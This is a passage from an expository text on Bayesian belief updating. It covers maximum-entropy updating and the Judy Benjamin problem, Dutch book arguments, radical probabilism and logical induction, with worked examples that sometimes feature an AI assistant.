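D(new, old) = D between the cells + the sum over all cells of new(Ei) × D inside Ei

The report fixes the first part. The second part is never negative, and it is zero if the probabilities conditional on each cell don't change. So minimising relative entropy implies rigidity, which Jeffrey had to assume. Rigidity may still fail for a particular piece of evidence, such as the glimpse of a tall left-handed thief.

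A constraint on an average leads to a different formula. Let X give each possibility a score, such as the number on the face of a die, and suppose the report fixes the average score. At the minimum, no small transfer of probability that preserves both the total and the average can reduce the relative entropy. This requires ln[new(w) / old(w)] to be a straight-line function of the score, so

new(w) = old(w) × t^X(w) / (the sum of old × t^X over all possibilities)

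Here t is whatever number produces the required average. Each extra point of score multiplies the probability by the same factor.

Suppose an updater thinks a die is fair, and so expects an average roll of 3.5, and then learns that the average is 4.5. The factor t is then about 1.449.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
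| New probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The same method can handle hard evidence and an average at once. *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (Giffin and Caticha, 2007) shows that the result is Bayes' theorem with one extra exponential factor of this kind.

### Constraints in turn and constraints together

When an updater imposes constraints one at a time, a later constraint can override an earlier one. In the two-village example, imposing 0.9 for rain in Barton and 0.1 for rain in Ashby one after the other gives the same results as Jeffrey updating, where the later report changes the probability set by the earlier one. If a single forecaster holds both figures at once, the rule gives one answer, which is the distribution closest to the prior among those that satisfy both constraints.

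The system can find this answer by iterative proportional fitting, which alternates the two Jeffrey updates until neither changes anything.

| Update | Probability of rain in Ashby | Probability of rain in Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Barton to 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.900 |
| Ashby to 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.549 |
| Barton to 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.900 |
| Ashby to 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.893 |
| Barton to 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.900 |
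| Ashby to 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

The procedure reaches the same distribution if it starts with Ashby. A Barton update multiplies both cells with rain in Barton by one number and both cells without it by another, and an Ashby update works the same way. The ratio (both × neither) / (Ashby only × Barton only) therefore stays at its original value of 81. Only one distribution has this ratio and gives rain a probability of 0.1 in Ashby and 0.9 in Barton. Its probabilities are about 0.80 for rain in Barton only, 0.10 for rain in both, 0.10 for rain in neither, and 0.00015 for rain in Ashby only.

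Diaconis and Zabell cautioned that this answer depends on the choice of measure. On a single partition, many ways of measuring distance lead to Jeffrey's result, but with two partitions they can disagree. For example, if the system swaps the distributions in the formula and minimises D(old, new), the probability of rain only in Ashby becomes about 0.005. The probability of rain in Barton, given rain in Ashby, is then about 0.95 instead of 0.998. Both distributions satisfy both reports, so the system can't choose between them based on what the forecaster said.

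According to Giffin and Caticha, an updater should impose an old constraint and a new one together if the old one is still valid when the new one arrives. If the new one supersedes the old, the updater should impose only the new one on its current beliefs. In their example, a factory makes loaded dice on which face 2 comes up twice as often as face 5 on average. Someone who buys one die should use this figure to set starting beliefs and then condition on throws of that die, which may contradict the figure because it describes the factory's output as a whole. An engineer who throws dice from the whole production to learn about the factory should impose the figure and the data together.

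Suppose a factory makes three kinds of coin, whose chances of heads are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A buyer starts with equal probabilities for the three kinds, then learns that the average chance of heads across the factory's coins is 0.6. The exponential formula gives the three kinds probabilities of about 0.18, 0.30 and 0.51. The buyer throws one coin three times and gets three tails. Conditioning on the throws lowers the expected chance of heads for that coin to about 0.30. If the buyer instead imposes the average and the throws together as constraints, the expected chance stays at 0.6, however many tails come up. It also ends at 0.6 if the buyer throws the coin first, learns the average afterwards and imposes each constraint as it arrives.

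Giffin and Caticha point out that when both constraints remain valid, imposing both on the already updated beliefs gives the same answer as imposing both on the original ones. So a system can remove the effect of order by keeping a list of the constraints that are still valid and imposing all of them together whenever a new one arrives. To maintain the list, it has to identify which reports replace earlier ones.

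### Judy Benjamin

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) tested the rule on a story adapted from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's Blue Army patrol gets lost during war games. The area has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives probability 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Just before her radio fails, an officer at her own headquarters tells her that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area.

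Maximum-entropy updating on the message lowers the probability of Red from 1/2 to 0.467. Most people think the message leaves it at 1/2. Grove and Halpern report that people overwhelmingly gave this answer when van Fraassen informally surveyed seminars and conference audiences.

To derive this, let r be the new probability of Red and q the reported probability. Splitting relative entropy over the partition "Red" and "Blue" gives

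D = r × ln(r / 0.5) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − r) / 0.5] + r × K(q)

K(q) = q × ln(q / 0.5) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / 0.5]

K(q) is the cost of changing the proportions inside Red. The proportions inside Blue stay the same, so they add nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r / (1 − r) = e^(−K(q))

For q = 3/4, K is 0.131, as in the first example above. The odds of Red are then e^(−0.131), or about 0.877 to 1, so the probability of Red is 0.467. The updated probabilities are about 0.35 for the Red Headquarters area, 0.12 for the Red Second Company area and 0.53 for Blue.

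In general, the rule multiplies the old odds of the condition by e^(−K), where K is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities given that condition. The grower's remark that a red tomato is ripe nine times in ten is a report of the same kind. It raises the probability of "ripe" given "red" from 0.75 to 0.9, so K is about 0.072, and the probability of "red" falls from 0.2 to 0.189.

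K is positive for every reported value except the old one. Red therefore falls whatever the officer reports, unless he reports exactly 1/2.

| Reported probability | 0.5 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probability of Red | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.467 | 0.409 | 0.333 |

This happens because rearranging Red adds r × K to the relative entropy, and this amount is smaller when Red is less probable. Gaifman and Vasudevan use this trade-off to prove a general result that Teddy Seidenfeld had published in 1987: if every possibility starts with a positive probability, any change to a conditional probability lowers the probability of its condition. They find the same effect under some other measures of information. Van Fraassen suggested that the thought of the enemy's headquarters was causing Judy to "indulge in wishful thinking".

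### A change that one can predict

Judy can work this out before she turns on the radio. If she expects to hear some figure but isn't sure it will be 1/2, she knows her probability for Red may fall and can't rise. Her expected later probability for Red is then less than 1/2, so her present probability of 1/2 violates the martingale condition. Grove and Halpern ask whether she should therefore raise her probability for Blue before hearing anything.

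Gaifman and Vasudevan call an updating method deceptive if there is some proposition whose probability goes down with every report that changes the agent's beliefs. They argue that an agent who knows her own method is deceptive in this way can't sincerely hold her current probability for that proposition. Their argument requires only that she accept that a report might change her mind, so she doesn't need probabilities for the possible reports.

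Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved a related theorem about averages in 1971. As Gaifman and Vasudevan explain it, for certain scores, no assignment of probabilities to the possible reports makes the later beliefs average out to the present ones, unless the report is certain to change nothing. In 1973 Shimony extended the result to every score with at least three different values.

The exponential formula shows why. For each reported average, the ratio of new to old probability is an exponential function of the score. The martingale condition requires these ratios, averaged over the possible reports, to equal 1 at every score. But an average of exponential curves bends upwards unless all the curves are flat, and a curve that bends upwards throughout can equal 1 at no more than two scores. With three or more scores, all the curves must be flat, so no report can change anything. (Reports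 of the highest or lowest possible average need separate treatment, but they don't rescue the condition.)

The die example shows the failure. The total probability of faces 2 to 5 starts at 0.667 and falls to 0.598 when the reported average is 4.5. Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that it falls for every reported average except 3.5. They then renumber the faces, swapping 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. Any report of the new average raises the probability of those same four faces, unless it changes nothing. The choice of numbering therefore determines the direction of any change before anyone reports a figure.

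With some scores, maximum-entropy updating avoids deceptive updates but still violates the martingale condition. Suppose a spinner has three equally likely outcomes that score 1, 2 and 4. No proposition about the outcome becomes less probable under every reported average, but Shimony's theorem still applies.

### How the officer chose the message

After van Fraassen wrote his paper, Williams pointed out that the rule agrees with conditioning when the officer reports a probability of 1. Judy then learns that she isn't in the Red Second Company area, and conditioning on this gives Blue a probability of 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. If Blue's probability stayed at 1/2 for every lower figure, it would have to jump to 2/3 when the figure reached 1. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification for the rule.

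But whether Judy should condition on "not in the Red Second Company area" depends on how the officer chose what to say. Suppose he knows where she is and names, at random, one of the three areas that she isn't in. If he names the Red Second Company area, the hint was equally likely from each of the other areas, so Blue rises to 2/3. Now suppose that he always talks about Red territory. If she is in Red, he names the Red area that she isn't in, and if she is in Blue, he tosses a coin between the two Red areas. The same hint is then certain if she is in the Red Headquarters area and has probability 1/2 if she is in Blue. The probability of Blue is

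(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) = 1/2

*Updating Probabilities* calls the set of four areas the naive space. It calls the larger space, which also includes what the source would have said in each case, the sophisticated space. Applying a rule in the naive space is a shortcut, and the result may not match the correct one, which comes from conditioning in the sophisticated space.

Grove and Halpern construct a sophisticated space for Judy, in which the message is a fact about headquarters' beliefs instead of a command to change her own. They assume that headquarters would always send a truthful message of this form, that Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the beliefs headquarters might have, and that she adopts the probabilities she expects headquarters to have. In this model, headquarters' opinion about Red and Blue is independent of its opinion about the two Red areas, so Judy's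 probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure headquarters reports. This holds even for a report of 1, because they read it as "within some small margin of 1". They grant that they could have made other assumptions, and that what counts as uniform depends on how one describes headquarters' beliefs.

For 0.467 to be correct, the message "3/4" would have to be about 1.14 times as likely if Judy is in Blue as if she is in Red. That may be true of a single message, but the rule requires every figure except 1/2 to be more likely if she is in Blue. This is impossible if headquarters always sends one message of this form, because the probabilities of all the messages add up to 1 in either territory. Judy could defend the rule only if headquarters might also have stayed silent or sent some other kind of message, and was more likely to do so if she was in Red.

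The joint answer for the two villages has a similar problem. *Updating Probabilities* considers a source that can report either of two pairs of figures for two overlapping propositions, such as rain in Ashby and rain in Barton. The rule can match conditioning in the sophisticated space for both pairs only if, within each pair, a Jeffrey update on one figure also produces the other. Almost no pairs meet this condition. According to the paper, an updater in many situations does better to ignore such information than to apply any of the standard rules in the naive space.

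### Conditionals and explanations

Other replies to van Fraassen rely on what Judy knows about the subject of the report. Following a proposal by Richard Bradley, Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem. Judy can assign probability 3/8 to the Red Headquarters area, 1/8 to the Red Second Company area and 1/2 to Blue, then make a Jeffrey update on those three cells. The rule doesn't supply the 1/2, so she has to judge for herself that the message has no bearing on whether she is in Red. Douven and Romeijn also propose distance measures that take into account how firmly an agent holds each proposition.

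In other cases, a report about a conditional probability should raise the probability of the condition. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) discusses an example from Douven and Richard Dietz. Harry is surprised to see Sue buying a ski outfit. He thinks it unlikely that she passed a recent exam, but then a friend tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her on a ski trip. Harry now thinks it more likely that she passed, because that would explain the outfit. Maximum-entropy updating on the friend's remark could only lower the probability that she passed.

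Eva and colleagues reply that Harry must also condition on the outfit, and that the outfit and the remark together raise the probability that Sue passed. This is right under plausible assumptions, but on their reading of the remark, only the outfit raises it. They treat the remark as "either Sue failed or she is going skiing". Conditioning on that rules out only the case where she passed and isn't going skiing, so it can't raise the probability that she passed.

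To explain why the remark itself raises the probability that Sue passed, Harry needs a causal model of the events behind it. Suppose he gives probability 0.3 to Sue having passed and, independently, 0.1 to her father having promised her a ski trip if she passed. If both are true, she is certain to go skiing. Otherwise, she goes with probability 0.02. She buys a ski outfit with probability 0.9 if she is going and 0.02 if she isn't. Seeing the outfit raises Harry's probability that she passed from 0.3 to 0.59, and then learning of the promise raises it to 0.91. If he hadn't seen the outfit, learning of the promise would have left it at 0.3.

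When the reported figure is less than 1, Eva and colleagues keep the idea of a smallest change but minimise D(old, new), the inverse of the usual measure. They defend this choice on grounds of accuracy. Apart from a constant, D(old, new) is the inaccuracy that the old beliefs lead one to expect from the new ones, if one scores beliefs by the logarithm of the probability they give to the truth. In Judy's case, the part that depends on r is

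−0.5 × ln r − 0.5 × ln(1 − r)

This is smallest at r = 1/2, whatever the officer reports. Judy can then satisfy the martingale condition if she expects the reported figures to average 1/2.

The inverse measure has its own drawbacks. Eva and colleagues use ordinary conditioning when the reported figure is 1, so the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 after a report of 0.999 but jumps to 2/3 after a report of 1. The measure also never changes the probability of the condition. That is appropriate for Judy if the message is irrelevant to whether she is in Red, but not for Harry, who still needs his causal model.

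### Where the entropy answer is right

*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) defends the entropy answer, arguing that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the rule and that the rule's opponents misapply independence assumptions.

The maximum-entropy rule has its clearest support when a report is based on many actual outcomes. *Updating Probabilities* notes that the rule then almost agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space. Suppose someone throws a fair die a thousand times and the average is 4.5. The probability that a given throw was a six is very close to the 0.347 in the table, because nearly all sequences with that average contain the faces in about the proportions the table gives.

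Judy's 0.467 is correct in a case of the same kind. Suppose a thousand patrols each land at random in one of the four areas, and a count shows that three quarters of those in Red are in the Headquarters area. Such an uneven split is less improbable if fewer patrols landed in Red, so the share in Red is probably a little below half, and most likely about 0.467. The martingale condition still holds in this case, because the count was almost certain to be close to half, where the rule changes almost nothing. But the officer's report was an estimate of where one patrol was, not a count of many patrols.

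On Gaifman and Vasudevan's reading, Jaynes himself used the method only to choose a starting distribution, and only where the constraints reflect everything physically at work in the experiment. A critic asked what in the physics of dice could make the maximum-entropy distribution plausible. Jaynes answered that carving out the spots shifts a die's centre of gravity, which should make the frequencies of the faces vary steadily with the number of spots. Someone who knows this has a reason to use the average under the ordinary numbering instead of the rearranged one. If later evidence contradicted the distribution, Jaynes would discard it and choose a new one under different constraints, so he did not need to apply one entropy update after another.

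An AI system that receives only "if Red, then 3/4" can't tell whether the figure is a count, a truthful estimate that headquarters would have sent regardless, or a hint sent for some other reason. Designers can make the system check whether an entropy update changes the probability of the condition (here, Red), and hold that probability fixed unless something in the report is evidence about it. Without this check, every new figure for the same conditional probability lowers the condition's probability again.

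## Radical probabilism: what constrains belief when no update rule is required

Each rule described so far takes a report in a particular form and turns old beliefs into new ones. Radical probabilism is Richard Jeffrey's view that rational belief need not rest on certainties or change by any fixed rule. Betting arguments still limit how an agent's beliefs at different times may relate to each other, even if the agent cannot say how it will update.

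### What Jeffrey kept and what he dropped

Jeffrey opposed what he called dogmatic probabilism, the view that every rational change of belief is a case of conditioning on something the agent has observed. We can break this view into five assumptions, of which Jeffrey kept two.

| Assumption | Dogmatic probabilism | Radical probabilism |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs come in degrees | Yes | Yes |
| At any one time, the degrees obey the laws of probability | Yes | Yes |
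| An observation makes some proposition certain | Yes | Not required |
| Probabilities conditional on that proposition stay as they were (rigidity) | Yes | Not required |
| Every rational change of belief comes from an observation | Yes | Not required |

Jeffrey was arguing against the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held that there is "No probability without certainty" (Skyrms 2006, *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*). For Lewis, a belief with probability 0.8 has to rest on something with probability 1. Jeffrey replied that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots" (quoted in Huttegger 2017, *Radical Probabilism*). According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, he also denied that there is an ideal, unbiased state of belief from which learning should begin.

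Jeffrey conditioning doesn't require evidence to be certain, but it still requires rigidity, and Jeffrey did not regard it as compulsory. He also wanted to allow for changes in belief that the agent can't plan. A mathematician may know in advance what to conclude if a calculation comes out at 7, but not what to conclude from a surprising proof, because that depends on how the proof stands up to a week of checking.

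Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, objects that because Jeffrey never solved the inputs problem, his account may require only that beliefs be coherent at each moment. Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, argues that on Jeffrey's view some probability judgements can be better than others even if all of them are subjective, and that a decision theory built on them can tell people what to do. Huttegger (2017) argues that the core Bayesian idea, that learning should fit new information consistently into old beliefs, also applies to learners with much more limited inputs than conditioning requires.

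### The betting argument for conditioning

The laws of probability relate beliefs held at the same time. As the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967, they do not require someone who learns E to adopt their old conditional probabilities given E as their new probabilities. David Lewis argued for this step in the 1970s using a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss.

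Take the assistant with the crate of tomatoes. It gives "red" a probability of 0.2, and "ripe" a probability of 0.75 given "red". Suppose it plans to set "ripe" to 0.6, instead of 0.75, if it learns that the tomato is red. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers three trades, each at a price that the assistant considers fair at the time:

1. Before the look, the bookmaker sells the assistant a ticket for $75. It pays $100 if the tomato is red and ripe, and refunds the $75 if the tomato isn't red.
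2. Also before the look, the bookmaker sells the assistant a ticket for $3 that pays $15 if the tomato is red.
3. If the tomato is red, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for $60, which is now the assistant's price for it.

If the tomato isn't red, the assistant gets its $75 back but loses the $3. If the tomato is red, the assistant loses $15 on the first ticket and wins $15 on the other, so it still loses the $3. If the plan were 0.9, the bookmaker would buy the first ticket from the assistant at $75 and sell it back at $90, with the same result. Only a plan to move to 0.75 avoids the loss.

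The bookmaker has to know the assistant's plan before the assistant looks, in order to decide whether to buy or sell the first ticket and how large to make the side bet. An assistant without a plan might expect that, if the tomato is red, it will think over everything it saw and end at 0.6 or 0.9 with equal probability. A bookmaker who has sold the first ticket for $75 makes money if the price falls to $60. But if the price rises to $90, the bookmaker must either buy the ticket back at a loss or wait and risk paying $100. No combination of bets guarantees a profit, because 0.75 is the average of 0.6 and 0.9.

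The argument therefore shows only that an agent should plan to condition on E if it knows how it will respond to learning E. Without that knowledge, an agent may adopt credences that differ from those conditioning would give, and still not expose itself to a sure loss.

### The same argument with soft evidence

Lewis's argument also assumes that the look makes "red" certain. In 1980 Brad Armendt asked whether a similar argument supports Jeffrey conditioning, and Skyrms developed one in 1987. Skyrms later gave a simpler version that runs over three days. Today the assistant has its original beliefs about the crate. Tomorrow it will look at a tomato in dim light, which will change its probability for "red" without making it certain. The day after, in good light, it will learn the colour. Skyrms assumes that the assistant will then have the same beliefs as if it had conditioned today's beliefs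 on the colour, so its probability for "ripe" will be 0.75 if the tomato is red and 0.125 if it isn't. In other words, he assumes that the dim look gave information only about colour.

If the dim look raises the probability of "red" to 0.8, Jeffrey's rule gives "ripe" a probability of 0.625. Suppose the assistant gives it 0.5 instead. The bookmaker pays the assistant $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the tomato is ripe, and sells the assistant a second ticket, worth $62.50 if the tomato is red, for 0.8 × $62.50 = $50. The two payments cancel. The next day, if the tomato turns out to be red, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back for $75 and pays out $62.50 on the second, making $12.50. If it isn't red, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back for $12.50 and pays nothing on the second, making the same profit.

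To do this, the bookmaker had to know how the assistant would respond to the colour. If the dim look might also have shown that the skin was soft, the assistant might not go to 0.75 on learning "red", and the bookmaker would no longer be sure of a profit. Skyrms notes that ordinary conditioning has the same limitation, because there is no argument for conditioning on a proposition unless the agent has learned only that proposition.

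Rigid updates don't guarantee coherence either. If an assistant starts at 0.2 for "red" and relies on the classifier that only reports 0.6 or 0.8, its current beliefs can be incoherent even if every update is rigid.

### What an agent without a plan still owes

Such an assistant breaks the martingale condition. Conditioning satisfies it automatically, but for an agent with no rule, the condition needs its own argument.

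Skyrms starts from a market in which probability plays no part. Suppose apples will cost $1 or $2 tomorrow and oranges will cost $1, while today apples cost $1 and oranges $3. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with part of the money, and keep $1. Tomorrow the apples will be worth at least $2, more than enough to buy the orange. Such a free profit exists exactly when today's prices aren't a weighted combination, with no negative weights, of the price lists possible tomorrow. Beliefs are the special case in which the goods are tickets that pay $1 if some proposition is true. The rule that probabilities of incompatible propositions add up also follows, but only if we assume that the truth will eventually be known and the bets settled. That assumption is safer for beliefs about tomorrow's beliefs, because bets on those can be settled tomorrow.

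The tomatoes give a Dutch book with numbers. Suppose the assistant gives "ripe" a probability of 0.25 today, but expects its probability tomorrow to be 0.4 on average. It can't say what will change its mind. Consider two tickets:

- The ripeness ticket pays $100 if the tomato is ripe. The assistant values it at $25 today.
- The opinion ticket pays, tomorrow, $100 times the assistant's probability for "ripe" at that time. The assistant values it at $40 today.

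The bookmaker buys the ripeness ticket from the assistant for $25 and sells it the opinion ticket for $40, which leaves the bookmaker $15 ahead. If the assistant's probability is 0.9 tomorrow, the bookmaker owes $90 on the opinion ticket but can sell the ripeness ticket back to the assistant for $90. If the probability is 0.1, both amounts are $10. The two amounts are always equal, so the bookmaker keeps the $15 whatever happens. If the assistant expected its probability to fall, the bookmaker would make the opposite trades.

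Here the bookmaker needed only today's two prices. The argument doesn't depend on how the assistant updates or on any evidence, so it applies to every agent that has an expectation about its own future belief and will later trade on that belief.

A similar argument gives a stronger condition, which philosophers discuss under the name of reflection and which we can call self-trust:

P today(A, given that P tomorrow(A) = y) = y

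Skyrms derives the equation from a pair of tickets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's probability for A is y, and the other pays $1 if, in addition, A is true. If tomorrow's probability isn't y, both tickets are worthless. If it is y, the first will be worth $1 and the second y dollars. The second ticket's price today must therefore be y times the first's, which is equivalent to the equation. Averaging over all the values y might take gives back the martingale condition.

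Skyrms also observes that this restores conditioning in one sense. A coherent agent with beliefs about its own future beliefs changes its mind by conditioning on propositions of the form "my probability for A is now y". But these propositions are nothing like the observations C. I. Lewis had in mind, and conditioning on them is useless as a method of updating, because the agent must first arrive at y in some other way.

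### Settling down

An agent that satisfies the martingale condition can't expect to change its mind back and forth forever. Suppose its probability for A is 0.4. If it gave a chance above 2/3 to ever reaching 0.6, the average of its later beliefs would be above 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, even if its belief fell to zero whenever it failed to reach 0.6, which the martingale condition rules out. So the chance is at most 2/3. The same reasoning about "not A" gives the same limit for falling back from 0.6 to 0.4. The agent must therefore give twenty such swings in a row a probability of at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003, and an endless series of them a probability of zero. Since this argument works for any two levels, the agent must be certain that its belief will converge to some value.

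This is a case of the martingale convergence theorem, which Skyrms summarises by saying that coherence entails convergence. The standard proof needs a version of the addition law for infinitely many propositions, which corresponds to allowing infinitely many bets at once. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, was unwilling to assume this version. According to Skyrms, Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) recovers a version of the result with only finitely many bets at each time.

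The weakness of this guarantee is that an agent can be certain its beliefs will converge and still be wrong. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, gives each hypothesis equal probability, and conditions on every toss. The coin is actually fair. Whenever heads and tails are level, the agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, and the next toss raises one to 2/3 and lowers the other to 1/3. A fair coin returns to level infinitely often, so the agent keeps changing its mind forever. It satisfies the martingale condition at every step, but its beliefs never settle because it gave probability zero to the coin being fair.

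Adding the hypothesis of a fair coin deals with this case, but other sequences cause the same trouble. Someone who initially regards every bias as equally likely will follow Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). If the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on in powers of five, the estimate at the end of each run goes 0.86, 0.19, 0.83, 0.17, and never settles. One can add hypotheses about runs as well, but the defender of conditioning must then keep repairing the starting beliefs after seeing what went wrong. The stronger forms of radical probabilism require an agent's beliefs to settle down on whatever sequence occurs.

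### Coming to agree

Convergence concerns a single agent, but we can also ask whether two agents who start with different opinions will come to agree. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave the classical answer for agents who update by conditioning. If both agents learn the same growing stream of evidence with certainty, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each is sure that their beliefs will become arbitrarily close on every question.

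Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, found that two agents' opinions merge under uncertain evidence if it is "solid", meaning that both agents adopt the same new probabilities on each partition. Their opinions need not merge if the evidence is "fluid", meaning that they share likelihood ratios instead.

For example, two agents might give "red" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, or odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. They receive an endless series of ever weaker hints with Bayes factors of 2, then the square root of 2, then its square root, and so on. The product of these factors approaches 4, so the first agent's odds approach 4 to 1 and the second's 36 to 1, which are probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.97. If they had instead adopted a common series of probabilities approaching 0.8, they would have agreed about the colour from the first report. The agents' probabilities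 would also converge under shared Bayes factors if the total evidence grew without limit, because odds of a million to one and nine million to one correspond to nearly the same probability.

Updating by likelihood ratios makes the order of reports irrelevant, but it also preserves the influence of each agent's starting opinions. This is appropriate if those opinions reflect real information. Otherwise, two systems that process the same feed correctly can disagree for ever.

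Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out what Huttegger's positive result requires. The partitions must become finer over time and eventually cover every question of interest. The agents' new probabilities must satisfy the martingale condition and must not concentrate on propositions that were initially nearly impossible. Under these conditions each agent's beliefs also settle, though not necessarily at 0 or 1. An agent might end at 0.8 with no further evidence to come, which Skyrms calls a maximally informed opinion. A conditioner in the same position would eventually learn the truth about every proposition that the observations determine.

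Stewart and Nielsen extend the result from pairs of agents to suitable sets of starting opinions. At each step, an agent can adopt the beliefs of any member of the set and still reach the consensus. They caution that convergence alone doesn't show that an agent reasoned well along the way. An agent whose beliefs stay within 1/n of the conditioner's at step n also converges to the truth, even if its beliefs are incoherent at every step.

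### Thinking longer

A critic could still object to the examples of glimpses and half-heard voices that something definite did reach the eye or the ear, and an ideal agent could have conditioned on it. The case for radical probabilism is much stronger when an agent changes its mind by thinking.

An agent that treats the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 as a typical odd number of its size should give it a probability of about 0.04 of being prime. If the agent then divides it by every prime below 1,000 and finds no factor, the probability rises to roughly a quarter. If it carries on, it eventually finds that 193,707,721 divides the number, and the probability falls to zero. The agent observed nothing outside itself during this process. It also could not have made these changes by conditioning on the results, because "193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1" is a truth of arithmetic. The laws of probability give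 every such truth a probability of 1 from the start, so an agent that fully obeyed them would have learned nothing from the divisions.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Logical Induction*, which gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and a theorem-prover announces new results day by day. The traders are computer programs. Each day the algorithm does the following:

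1. It simulates a growing list of traders, whose orders depend on the day's prices.
2. It limits each trader to a budget, so that no trader can lose more than it has, and pools their orders.
3. It searches for prices at which the pooled orders could gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out.
4. It adopts those prices as its beliefs for the day.

The result satisfies what Garrabrant and colleagues call the logical induction criterion, under which no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The criterion is restricted to fast traders because no agent with limited time is safe from a bookmaker with a much larger computer, who could prove theorems before the agent does or even work out what the agent will believe tomorrow.

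Convergence now follows from a simple trading strategy. A trader buys a $100 ticket whenever the price is below $40 and sells it when the price is above $60. It makes at least $20 on every round trip and never has much more than $40 at stake. If the price kept moving between these levels forever, the trader's profits would be unlimited, which the criterion rules out. Convergence holds on every sequence of results, including ones the agent thought impossible, so this guarantee is stronger than the conditioner's guarantee about its coin. A similar strategy improves calibration. If statements priced at $80 keep turning out true nine times in ten, a trader can profit by buying tickets on them, and its orders push the price up. Conditioning has no comparable mechanism for correcting a bad starting point.

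The algorithm is a method of updating, which Jeffrey never provided, but it doesn't use conditioning or any other rule in this account. Each day's beliefs are whatever prices balance the orders, and more than one set of prices may do so. One can always describe the change afterwards as virtual evidence, but only by working out the likelihood ratios from the new beliefs. Jeffrey assumed that beliefs obey the laws of probability, but after any finite time the algorithm's beliefs obey them only approximately. A computer could run the algorithm in principle, but it is far too slow to use. Its value so far is as a proof that an agent with no conditioning rule can still have good long-run properties.

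### Learning and tampering

An agent that changes its mind without following a rule needs some way to tell a change of mind from damage. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a bridge being safe and is offered a pill that will change that probability to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, whether or not the bridge is safe. Its expected probability after the pill is also 0.5, so the martingale condition does not rule out taking it.

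Self-trust does fail here, but in an awkward way. Asked today how likely the bridge is to be safe if the pill leaves it at 0.9, a sensible agent answers 0.5, because the pill knows nothing about bridges. The equation demands 0.9. A bookmaker can exploit the gap:

- The bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for $50 that pays $100 if the bridge is safe, on the condition that they cancel the sale if the pill leaves the agent at 0.1.
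- The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for $20 that pays $40 if the pill leaves it at 0.9.

If the agent ends at 0.9, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back for $90, a gain of $40, and pays out $40 on the other ticket. If it ends at 0.1, the bookmaker cancels the first sale and pays nothing. The bookmaker keeps the $20 in either case.

The betting argument therefore implies that the agent that distrusts the pill is irrational, while one that would believe anything the pill made it believe is not. That is clearly wrong. The agent's opinion today was fine, and its mistake, if it made one, was to take the pill or to keep trading afterwards. Examples like this are one reason philosophers still dispute Dutch books over time, whose status Stewart and Nielsen describe as a matter of "considerable controversy".

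The axioms can't separate the two cases because they apply to a series of probability distributions, not to how each distribution came about. A week of careful thought and the pill may produce the same distribution. A radical probabilist therefore also needs a view about which processes count as good reasoning. The agent then trusts the next output of such a process, rather than whatever it happens to believe next. It can also trust someone else's process if it thinks that person is better informed. But two agents can each be coherent without trusting each other, so replacing one agent's beliefs with the other's halfway through may produce a series that neither would endorse.

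Logical induction offers one way to distinguish future beliefs worth trusting from those that may be corrupted. The algorithm comes to trust its own future beliefs in a slightly weaker sense than the equation above. The equation has to be weakened because of statements such as "tomorrow's probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's probability is 0.4, the statement is true, so 0.4 is the wrong probability to give it. The algorithm trusts its output as defined mathematically. It has no such reason to trust whatever number is in the computer's memory tomorrow, since a stray cosmic ray could have changed a bit.

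Logical induction helps less with a system that learns from people and documents. It assumes its theorem-prover is a source of truth, so the question of whether that input is corrupt never arises. When an AI assistant reads a persuasive article, any resulting change in its beliefs might be learning or tampering. Coherence doesn't determine which influences the assistant should accept, so its designers have to specify them.

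### Can a machine take its inputs as certain?

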